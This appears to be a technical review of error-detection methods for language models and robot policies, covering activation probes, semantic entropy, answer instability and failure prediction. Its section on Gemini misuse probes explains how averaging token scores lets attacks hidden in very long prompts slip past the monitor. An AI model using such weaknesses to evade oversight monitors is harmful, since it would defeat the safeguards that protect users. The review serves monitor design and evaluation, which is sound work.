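Carmichael removes confidence when building the target and removes it again when testing the probe. The remaining correlation could be a by-product of this construction. Six tests address the possibility:

- Fitting the first regression on separate documents changed ρ by at most 0.017 in four models.
- Simple statistics of the same activations, such as their norm or the share of active coordinates, gave values between −0.110 and −0.002 on GPT-2.
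- The same procedure found almost nothing in Llama 3.2 3B (0.091).
- It also failed on Qwen 2.5 7B when the probe learned from ordinary web pages instead of Wikipedia (−0.029).
- Probes with random weights scored close to zero.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real labels.

Shuffling the labels is the most direct check for an artefact of the formula, because such an artefact should survive shuffling. The web-page test supports the same conclusion, since probes fitted on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their signal on web pages. It also exposes a weakness, because five of the seven models had a negative ρ when the probe was fitted on web pages directly. Carmichael suggests that this is because noisier text makes the target noisier.

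### Models without a readable signal

Pythia is a family of open language models that share training data and most of their training recipe, which lets researchers compare architectures. Carmichael treats ρ values up to 0.15 as too low to count as a signal.

| Pythia model | Layers, heads | ρ after confidence and norm | After the final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6, 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
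| 160M | 12, 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24, 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16, 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24, 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated data | 24, 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32, 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32, 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36, 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

Only the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads fall below the limit. Size cannot be the cause, since the 1B model stays above the limit while both a smaller and a larger model fall below it. Depth and head count change together in this family, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Nonlinear probes did not recover the signal either.

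Saved checkpoints show that the 1.4B model had a signal early in training (0.314 after 1,000 steps) and lost it while its predictions kept improving. The decline was uneven, with values of 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end, so the final value may depend partly on when training stopped.

The paper's title is too strong for models trained with different recipes. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but their values are 0.313 and 0.093. A developer cannot tell from the architecture whether a probe will add to confidence, and has to measure it on the specific model.

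### Confident errors caught by the probe

Carmichael also applied probes fitted on Wikipedia to three question-answering tasks and three models. One monitor flagged the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence, and the other flagged the 20% with the highest probe scores. In seven of the nine combinations, between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. In the other two, the shares were 6.6% and 4.1%. The claim that the probe catches about one in eight errors that confidence misses is based on the first seven.

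Flagging cases at random could work about as well as the probe. If confidence flags 35% of the errors, flagging a random 20% of cases will catch another 13% of all errors (0.20 × 0.65). Carmichael calculated this baseline for GPT-2 predicting ordinary text, where random flags caught 13.0% and the probe caught 14.9%. With 10% of cases flagged, random flags caught 8.1% and the probe caught 10.8%. There is no such baseline for the question-answering tasks, so the one-in-eight figure is not evidence that the probe helped there. A fairer comparison would also let confidence alone flag as many cases as the two monitors flag together.

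The probe was little better than chance at detecting the errors that matter most here, which are fluent, confident falsehoods. Its AUROC on such answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was between 0.499 and 0.568.

### Do probes find errors that the outputs hide?

The argument for hidden knowledge is that some models' activations distinguish right from wrong better than their answers do. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to identify the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. But this comparison uses only the option each model chose, and the probabilities it assigned to the options may hold the same information as its activations.

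Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared a probe with the model's own answer scores. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe tested on unfamiliar logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's YES and NO scores, used without a probe, reached 0.887. The model always answered YES because this difference was always positive, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Raising the cut-off for a YES increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead in AUROC over the score difference was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

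When models wrote out their conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted errors better than the probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probes 0.818. Many wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to recognise from the text alone.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, compared probes with a stronger baseline that combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples. They then added a hidden-state probe to this baseline and measured the gain. One task asked for cybersecurity identifiers, which models sometimes invent, and the other was multiple choice.

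| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 |

The gains in AUROC range from 0.0016 to 0.039, but much of that variation reflects how much room the baseline left for improvement. One minus AUROC is the share of failure-success pairs ranked in the wrong order, and using the hidden states reduced that share by 14% to 17% in all four rows, a modest but consistent improvement. The identifier results may not hold for new identifiers, because the same identifiers could appear in both the fitting and the test data.

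The evidence for probes is stronger before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examined 412 responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a classifier based on the words so far. However, only 45 of the answers were wrong, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based method. On complete reasoning traces, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a smaller gap, with 0.81 for the probe and 0.77 to 0.78 for a text baseline.

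Armstrong and colleagues report a wider gap, 0.693 against 0.578, but they compare against a single score based on the answer's log-probability. Their paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so this gap is weak support for hidden knowledge.

On balance, probes mostly recover confidence and other information already available in the output, and add a little beyond it. Anyone who can run a probe can also read the output probabilities, so the decision to use one should depend on how much it improves on a good output baseline. That improvement is likely to be largest when the output is uninformative because the model is badly calibrated or has not answered yet.

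### Correctness probes on new datasets

Even a small gain is useful only if it survives a change of data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their correctness direction on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. Four of their six models show the pattern:

| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Simple arithmetic | Olympic medals | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
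| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |

The direction carried over to most factual questions but hardly at all to GSM8K, likely because the answer to a word problem depends on reasoning the model has not yet done when the probe reads its activations. A classifier that used only a text embedding of the question did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but worse on birth years and cities for all six.

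These baselines did not include the model's token probabilities, so the direction may well be a form of confidence. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had especially low scores. Results for Llama 3.1 8B also suggest this, since its direction works well on trivia but Carmichael found almost no signal in that model after controlling for confidence. However, the two studies predict different things, and correctness may be detectable in the model's internal features in a way that token loss is not.

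Jafar and colleagues found weaker transfer on harder material. When they fitted a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others of the same kind, average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 across nine medical datasets and from 0.759 to 0.709 across five reading-comprehension datasets. AUROC for individual pairs of medical datasets ranged from 0.378 to 0.808, but some test sets contained only eight errors, so the extremes are unreliable. Probes moved between medical questions and reading comprehension did no better than guessing (0.500 and 0.489).

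Training the probe on all the other medical datasets together raised its average score on an unseen one to 0.627. Keeping only 250 of the 2,560 coordinates raised it further, to 0.689 with the best selection method. Ten random choices of 250 coordinates averaged 0.678, so most of the improvement came from fitting fewer weights rather than from which coordinates were kept.

Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much more accurate a probe was than a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. On new datasets, the Llama probe kept 81% of this margin, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline on average. Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions, biology and common misconceptions were almost at right angles,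 so a probe trained on one kind of question was of little use for predicting errors on another.

Some high scores come from the way researchers build the benchmark. In *teacher forcing*, the model reads answers written in advance instead of producing its own, and a detector can learn to recognise how those answers were made. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that this inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used benchmarks. Two supervised probes still reached 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes* obtained its 0.894 on RAGTruth after training on that benchmark's own training data, so the low scores probably come from poor transfer as much as from RAGTruth itself.

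### Probes in production traffic

The best-documented probes in a commercial product are designed to detect misuse rather than error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the internal features of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Error probes are fitted in the same way, and the problems Kramár and colleagues encountered would also affect them.

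The largest problem was prompt length. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is almost −1, so the probe misses the attack. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because a single high-scoring token can trigger one.

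| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Only the probe in the last row had long prompts in its training data, which made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token window for further tests because its overall error was significantly lower than that of the older probe designs. It also came close to the probe in the last row without training on long prompts. An error probe that averages over a long agent run could suffer the same dilution, although they did not test one.

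Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a *cascade*. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them from the prompt. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also report that another cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

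A good threshold also depends on real traffic. Almost all requests are harmless, so Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They set thresholds on data that differed from the test data, to imitate the move into production. A threshold can fail on new data even when the probe still ranks requests well. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), thresholds for harmful-request probes did not transfer from one dataset to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

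## Using the model's own disagreement as the training target

An error probe is trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong. A developer without these labels can instead train the probe to predict how much the model's answers to the same question differ from each other, so the training targets come from the model alone.

### Measuring disagreement over ten answers

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, with some randomness switched on.

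| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

One measure of variability is the share of answers that differ from the most common one,

V = 1 − max p(a),

where p(a) is the share of answers with wording a. The entropy of these shares, which Arana and colleagues use as their instability score U, also depends on how the remaining answers divide up. If each wording counts as a separate answer, V is 0.60 and U is 1.47 (with natural logarithms). Both figures overstate the disagreement, because seven of the ten answers mean Canberra.

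*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. A separate model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, compares the answers, and two of them go into the same group if each implies the other. The score is

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Here the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is 0.80. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. This is the simpler of two versions. The other also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer, which many commercial interfaces do not reveal.

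### Answer instability in four language models

Arana and colleagues tested whether variation among a model's answers predicts errors when the answers aren't grouped by meaning. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku each answered 130 prompts five times. The entropy of the five answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.963 on tasks with strict output constraints, 0.680 on reasoning problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions.

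It performed about as well as semantic entropy on all the models and tasks. Most of the answers were numbers, option letters or outputs in a fixed format, so semantic entropy had few paraphrases to merge. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on free text, where the Canberra problem arises.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 381 | 40 |
| At least one answer differs | 38 | 61 |

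An alarm triggered by any disagreement would therefore catch 61 of 101 errors (60%), with a false-positive rate of 9%. Arana and colleagues add that the threshold needs no careful tuning, because every value up to 0.5 gives the same coverage (81.0%) and accuracy (90.5%). The results are identical because five answers can produce only seven entropy values, none of which lies between 0 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.6, the system also accepts cases where one of the five answers differs from the rest, and accuracy drops to 84.2%.

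Arana and colleagues also used the score to decide which answers to redo with step-by-step reasoning. Redoing only the unstable ones raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Redoing everything raised it to 100%, but the selective policy used 22.5% fewer tokens. The selective policy left 40 of 520 answers wrong, which matches the number of stable wrong answers. These figures suggest the models could have corrected those 40 too, but the policy didn't redo them because they were stable. Some of the gain comes from the step-by-step prompting itself, as Arana and colleagues acknowledge.

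### Predicting the disagreement in one pass

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, moved that cost into development:

1. For each training question, store the hidden state at one layer, either at the last token of the prompt or at the end of the model's answer.
2. Sample ten answers and compute H.
3. Divide the questions into high and low entropy, at the cut that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
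4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts "high" or "low" from the hidden state.

In deployment, the probe reads one activation. If that activation comes from the last token of the prompt, the score is ready before the model starts to answer. No step uses ground-truth answers, so the probe could be trained on any suitable set of questions.

Across models and datasets, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. Kossen and colleagues suspect that, for one model, the probe scored high on the biomedical dataset BioASQ just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which are common there and whose answers can have few different meanings. A better check used trivia questions and Llama-2-7B. Adding to each prompt a passage that contained the answer raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also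 fell, although its training data had included no prompts with passages.

Semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness detected wrong answers about equally well on tasks in the training data, with an average AUROC difference of under 3 percentage points in either direction. On tasks absent from the training data, the semantic entropy probes led by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Sampling ten answers worked better than either type of probe.

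Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why probes trained on disagreement outperform correctness probes on new tasks. Disagreement is a property of the model, so the activations may encode it more directly than they encode whether an answer matches an outside reference. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset, which helps little on another. The second explanation fits the weak transfer that Jafar and colleagues found between medical datasets.

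### Results on newer models

Two studies from Oxford compared both kinds of probe with sampled semantic entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models of similar size. The table gives average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

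| Dataset | Models | Sampled semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU, open-ended questions | 7 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The correctness probe leads the semantic entropy probe by 0.01 to 0.06 in four of the five rows, so training on correctness labels adds about that much when the test questions come from the same dataset as the training questions. These results don't test Kossen and colleagues' claim about new tasks, where the order may reverse. Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe scored higher than sampled semantic entropy for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844) but lower for Ministral-8B (0.750 against 0.823).

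The four-model study also combined pairs of scores with a small logistic regression. Averaged over the models, adding the semantic entropy probe to the correctness probe raised AUROC from 0.801 to 0.824 on TriviaQA, from 0.721 to 0.732 on BioASQ and from 0.659 to 0.662 on MedicalQA. Adding the correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy helped on TriviaQA (0.826 to about 0.84) but hurt on BioASQ (0.760 to 0.744) and MedicalQA (0.702 to 0.691). The per-model results for sampled semantic entropy therefore do not support the paper's claim that combining scores consistently improves AUROC. With 150 test questions per model and dataset, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise.

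The seven-model study was mainly a test of a more ambitious target. A semantic entropy probe predicts one number, whereas *semantic self-distillation* predicts the whole spread of answers. For each training question, the researchers sampled 32 answers and converted each into a vector z that represents its meaning. A small network then learned to turn the prompt's activation into a probability density q(z), built from several bell curves. The warning score is

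−log ∫ q(z)² dz,

which is low when the density is concentrated in one place. Its AUROC was 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU, so as an error detector it is no better than the simpler probe. On TriviaQA it did match the spread of the 32 sampled answers it had learned to imitate (0.699). What it adds is a way to check a particular answer: if q(z) is very low there, the answer is unlike anything the model would be expected to say to that prompt.

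A developer can also use the model's uncertainty about a given statement as the training target. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), a language model reasons step by step about whether a statement is correct, and its uncertainty serves as a substitute label for training a probe on its internal states. The paper avoids sampling answers to a question because that takes a lot of computation, and because a vague question can produce answers that do not match the statement.

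### Training on altered inputs

Some batch monitors measure disagreement among several randomly sampled classifier heads, and robot monitors measure it among randomly sampled actions. Two other studies create disagreement by changing the input.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, moved the camera. They took nine frozen vision models and measured how much the features f of a photograph change between neighbouring viewpoints:

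instability(v) = average over nearby views u of d(f(v), f(u)),

where d is the cosine distance between two feature vectors. One dataset, ABO, shows 8,200 household objects from 72 angles each, and the other, CO3D, consists of frames from real videos. The 3% of views with the highest scores counted as unstable. Some were *accidental* views, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on, which hide the object's shape. Others were angles that the model had probably rarely met in training.

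A deployed system usually has only one photograph of an object, with no neighbouring views for comparison. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict from a single view's features whether that view was unstable, keeping all views of each object in either the training set or the test set. The classifier was right for 82% to 97% of test views on ABO and 72% to 77% on CO3D, depending on the vision model. Since 97% of all views are stable, these accuracies are informative only if the test set contained similar numbers of stable and unstable views.

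Accuracy was also lower on unstable views. On ABO, a linear classifier on CLIP features was 89.6% accurate for stable views, 74.0% for unusual ones and 63.2% for accidental ones. The nine models had largely different sets of unusual views (the average overlap between two models' sets was 0.12), so a developer has to measure instability on the deployed model.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) added irrelevant details to physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules for all four floor areas, but its probability for that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest area than with the smallest. The researchers built 155 such families of four prompts and used algebra software to verify that the added detail could not affect the answer. They called a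 family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5, which means the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Of the 140 families in the main test, half were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe on Qwen's hidden states predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760 when it averaged the four prompts and 0.747 from a single prompt. A classifier that used only the entropy of the next-token distribution reached 0.727, and the difference was too small to establish that the probe was better. Computing this target requires the correct answer, and the floor-area problem shows that the target does not measure error. Counting how often the answer changes would require no labels, but it would have missed that problem.

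### Instability within a single answer

Chen and colleagues use the peak of I_t as their score, where I_t is the jump in the next-token distribution plus that distribution's entropy. They compute both parts from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, without repeated runs or a trained probe.

On 300 school mathematics problems, a measure computed from only the first 50 tokens reached an AUROC of 0.665 with Llama-3.2-1B. The 95% interval is wide, at about 0.55 to 0.77, because the model solved only 37 of the problems (12%). On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the same measure reached 0.615. The settings must have differed between the two tests, because the model solved 43% of the problems in the full set.

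Most of the signal that Chen and colleagues describe as dynamic seems to be ordinary uncertainty. Over whole runs, the highest entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.650, the largest jump had 0.511, and the two together had 0.657. Shuffling the order of the distributions before computing the score lowered the combined AUROC only to 0.652. Order mattered a little more in the first 50 tokens, where shuffling lowered AUROC from 0.664 to 0.641.

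The timing of the peak may also help predict accuracy, but the evidence is thin. In 100 separate runs, accuracy was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the answer and 14% when it came in the second half. The 14% figure comes from only 14 runs, two of which were correct.

On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the signal reversed. Its AUROC was 0.054, so correct answers almost always had higher instability than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to most errors being stable. But the model got only 2.7% of the questions right, about 8 of 300, which is far below chance. The scoring rule compared the first line of the output with the reference, so it may have rejected many answers for their format. Even so, the result suggests that a score's direction, if fixed on one task, may be reversed on another.

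### Consistent errors and harmless variety

In Arana and colleagues' data, all five answers agreed in 40% of the errors, so no threshold on the answers' entropy could have caught those errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) measured certainty in several ways and found that 10% to 40% of hallucinations had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) applied much the same analysis to wrong answers on questions where the model has the relevant knowledge, and found that 9% to 43% were above the threshold.

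These shares depend on how many answers the researchers sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent only if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time. The probability that every sample gives that answer is 0.59 with five samples but only 0.21 with 15. More samples therefore expose some errors that look stable with five, but not errors that the model makes every time.

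A semantic entropy probe also misses consistent errors, because it is trained to give them the same low score as consistent correct answers. A correctness probe can learn to tell the two apart, but it needs the ground-truth labels that this approach was meant to avoid. Among the many TriviaQA questions where Qwen3-4B had a semantic entropy of almost zero, the correctness probe often gave wrong answers a higher risk score than correct ones. This matters most for a system that must keep its error rate low. With Ministral-8B on BioASQ, no entropy score could bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 15% without rejecting nearly all answers, while scores that included the correctness probe came closer to strict targets.

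Disagreement can also be harmless. A model asked to name a river in Austria could give ten different rivers, all correct, and receive the maximum semantic entropy of 2.30. Grouping by meaning does not help, because the answers mean different things. Even on questions with one right answer, 38 of the 99 unstable cases in Arana and colleagues' study were correct. When only one sample differed from the rest, nearly half were correct. The same is true of vision models. On CO3D, a linear classifier on the features of SigLIP, one of the nine vision models, was right for 99.9% of stable views and 99.1% of unusual unstable views, so an alarm on the unusual unstable views would nearly always be false.

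## Early warning during a robot's run

A robot monitor has to raise the alarm while someone can still act on it, because a physical mistake such as dropping a glass can't be discarded like a wrong answer from a language model.

The robots in this section run on *vision-language-action policies*, networks that take camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and output the next few movements. The robot carries out some of these movements, then the policy runs again on new images, so one bad movement changes every later input. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of such policies at 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. With enough warning of a failure, the robot could stop, back up or ask a person for help.

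### Failure onset, detection time and lead time

The *failure onset*, t_fail, is the step at which the policy makes an obvious mistake, or stalls so badly that someone needs to step in. The *pre-failure window* is the last K steps before the onset. The *detection time*, t_det, is the first step at which the monitor's score reaches its threshold. The *lead time* is the difference,

lead time = t_fail − t_det.

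Suppose a robot drops a mug at step 300 of a 500-step run. An alarm at step 280 has a lead time of 20 steps, or one second if the robot takes 20 steps per second. An alarm at step 450 has a lead time of −150 steps. Many studies compute AUROC from each run's highest score, so a late alarm counts as much as an early one.

Lead times mean little without the false-positive rate. A monitor that raised an alarm at step 5 of every run would have a lead time of 295 steps here, but its alarms would not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

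### FAIL-Detect: learning from successes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. A robot putting a square on a peg may drop it early, drop it late, leave it tilted or never pick it up. Their method, FAIL-Detect, fits a score to successful demonstrations, then uses successful runs of the policy to set a threshold that changes during a run.

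Their most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into Gaussian noise. Each observation consists of image features and the robot's state. The score for a new observation is the squared length of its noise vector, which tends to be unusually large if the observation is unlike those in the demonstrations.

Using the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These scores were chosen after the outcomes were known, so a developer who has to commit to one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. On average, the best alarms came before a successful run would have ended, but they may still have come after the mistake. In one example, the alarm came as the square slipped out of the gripper, so it detected the failure promptly but gave no advance warning.

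Thresholds from normal runs still worked after a simulated bump moved the camera by 10 cm. They often failed on real robots that had to fold a crumpled towel or wipe up a spill with a towel of an unfamiliar colour. Most scores did worse on these tasks, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because even the successful runs were slower and jerkier than usual. Resetting the threshold with successful runs from the changed setting helped, but someone has to collect those runs first.

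### SAFE: learning from whole runs

A general-purpose policy is often given new tasks and completes many of them, so a monitor that treats novelty as failure would raise many false alarms. Gu and colleagues therefore train their detector, SAFE, on both successful and failed runs from several tasks. Each run has one label, success or failure, and nobody needs to mark when a failure began.

SAFE reads the policy's last-layer activation h at each step. In its simpler version, a small network g scores each activation, and the run's score so far is the sum

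s_t = σ(g(h_1)) + … + σ(g(h_t)).

Training pushes this sum up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. Another version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running summary at each step. The idea came from a two-dimensional map of one policy's activations, in which failing runs of different tasks ended up in the same region. In one of these runs, the activations entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot.

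The table gives AUROC averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator.

| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running sum | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (cosine) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |

The distance scores and logpZO also used failure labels here. Each compared a step with both successful and failed runs and took the difference, so SAFE's advantage on unseen tasks cannot come from having more labels. In two of the four combinations, scores that compare ten sampled actions did slightly better than SAFE on unseen tasks, but drawing the samples made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

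Each AUROC uses the highest score in the whole run, so it includes alarms raised after the failure. Gu and colleagues also marked failure times by hand and found that SAFE could raise alarms early in a run, "potentially before the failure happens". They compared average times, so their result does not show how many failures had a timely alarm.

### The OpenVLA experiment

Mahato and Ren gave their probe the narrower task of picking out the last few steps before a failure. They ran a frozen OpenVLA policy on five tasks from LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long manipulation tasks, with 20 runs per task in each condition. Only the camera image changed between conditions. A black rectangle over part of the image cut successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17.

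At each step they stored one activation, from inside the feedforward part of a layer, as the policy produced the last token of its action. They tested layers 8, 10 and 16 of the model's 32, with a separate set of runs for each.

A program set the failure time at the first of three events: gripping the wrong object, dropping an object, or making almost no progress towards the target for 25 steps. If none of these occurred in a failed run, it used the time limit. With a window of K = 20 and a failure at step 300, the fitting labels are as follows:

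- Steps 280 to 300 are positive.
- Steps 240 to 279 are left out, because it is unclear which class they belong to.
- Steps before 240 are negative, as are all steps of successful runs.

For evaluation they used K = 15, so the positive steps in this example would start at 285. They acknowledge the mismatch. The results for steps in failed runs with the black rectangle were:

| Signal | Measure | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
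|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |
| Logistic probe | AUPRC | 0.229 | 0.092 | 0.352 |
| Direction from successful to failed runs | AUROC | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |
| Direction from successful to failed runs | AUPRC | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.057 |

The baseline, disagreement among the actions chosen for jittered images, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

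The probe's AUPRC of 0.352 is much lower than its AUROC of 0.972 because positive steps are rare. A 500-step failed run has only 16, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.03. The probe does far better than that, but many steps outside the window still rank above steps inside it.

Mahato and Ren then applied the layer-16 probe, without refitting, to runs in which the camera image jittered. AUROC fell to 0.689 and AUPRC to 0.062. They also shifted the colours in 100 runs, but none of these failed, so they could not measure how well the probe detected failures there. The absence of failures is strange, since the policy failed 43 times on unaltered images, and it casts some doubt on how comparable the conditions are.

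### Separability and prediction

The fitting and evaluation runs used the same five tasks, starting layouts and random seed. The image changes depended only on the seed, task, run number and step. An evaluation run could therefore match a fitting run almost step for step, and the probe would then be scoring near-copies of the labelled activations it was fitted on.

The 0.972 shows only that a linear boundary can separate the steps just before failure from the other steps in these runs. Prediction requires the boundary to work in a run with a new layout, which this result does not establish. Keeping whole runs together when splitting the data, the usual protection against this kind of leakage, would not help because the near-copy is in a different run. A valid test would need new layouts or seeds.

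The probe might also be detecting how far the run has progressed. If every failure is a timeout at step 500, the positive steps are the last 16 of each run, and a step counter would have an AUROC of 1 without detecting anything about the failure. Mahato and Ren list task progress among the cues that their probe may use, but their comparison does not include a step counter. The camera-jitter result shows that the probe responds to more than the black rectangle, but it does not rule out a progress cue, which would carry over to jittered images as well.

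Nobody checked the failure times by hand. A stall or timeout may be logged long after the run became unrecoverable, in which case the "early" window comes after the real mistake. The program also deletes events from runs that later succeed, so the final outcome affects which events count as failures.

Warnings triggered by the layer-16 score briefly paused the robot. With the black rectangle, their lead time was 182 steps, even though the probe was trained on a 20-step window. There were about ten warnings per run, so some of that lead probably comes from alarms unrelated to the failure. The probe also raised 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images.

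### VLA-TUG: labelling the steps before failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alarms come before the failure on tasks absent from the fitting data. Its probe, VLA-TUG, reads the activations of two general-purpose robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7.

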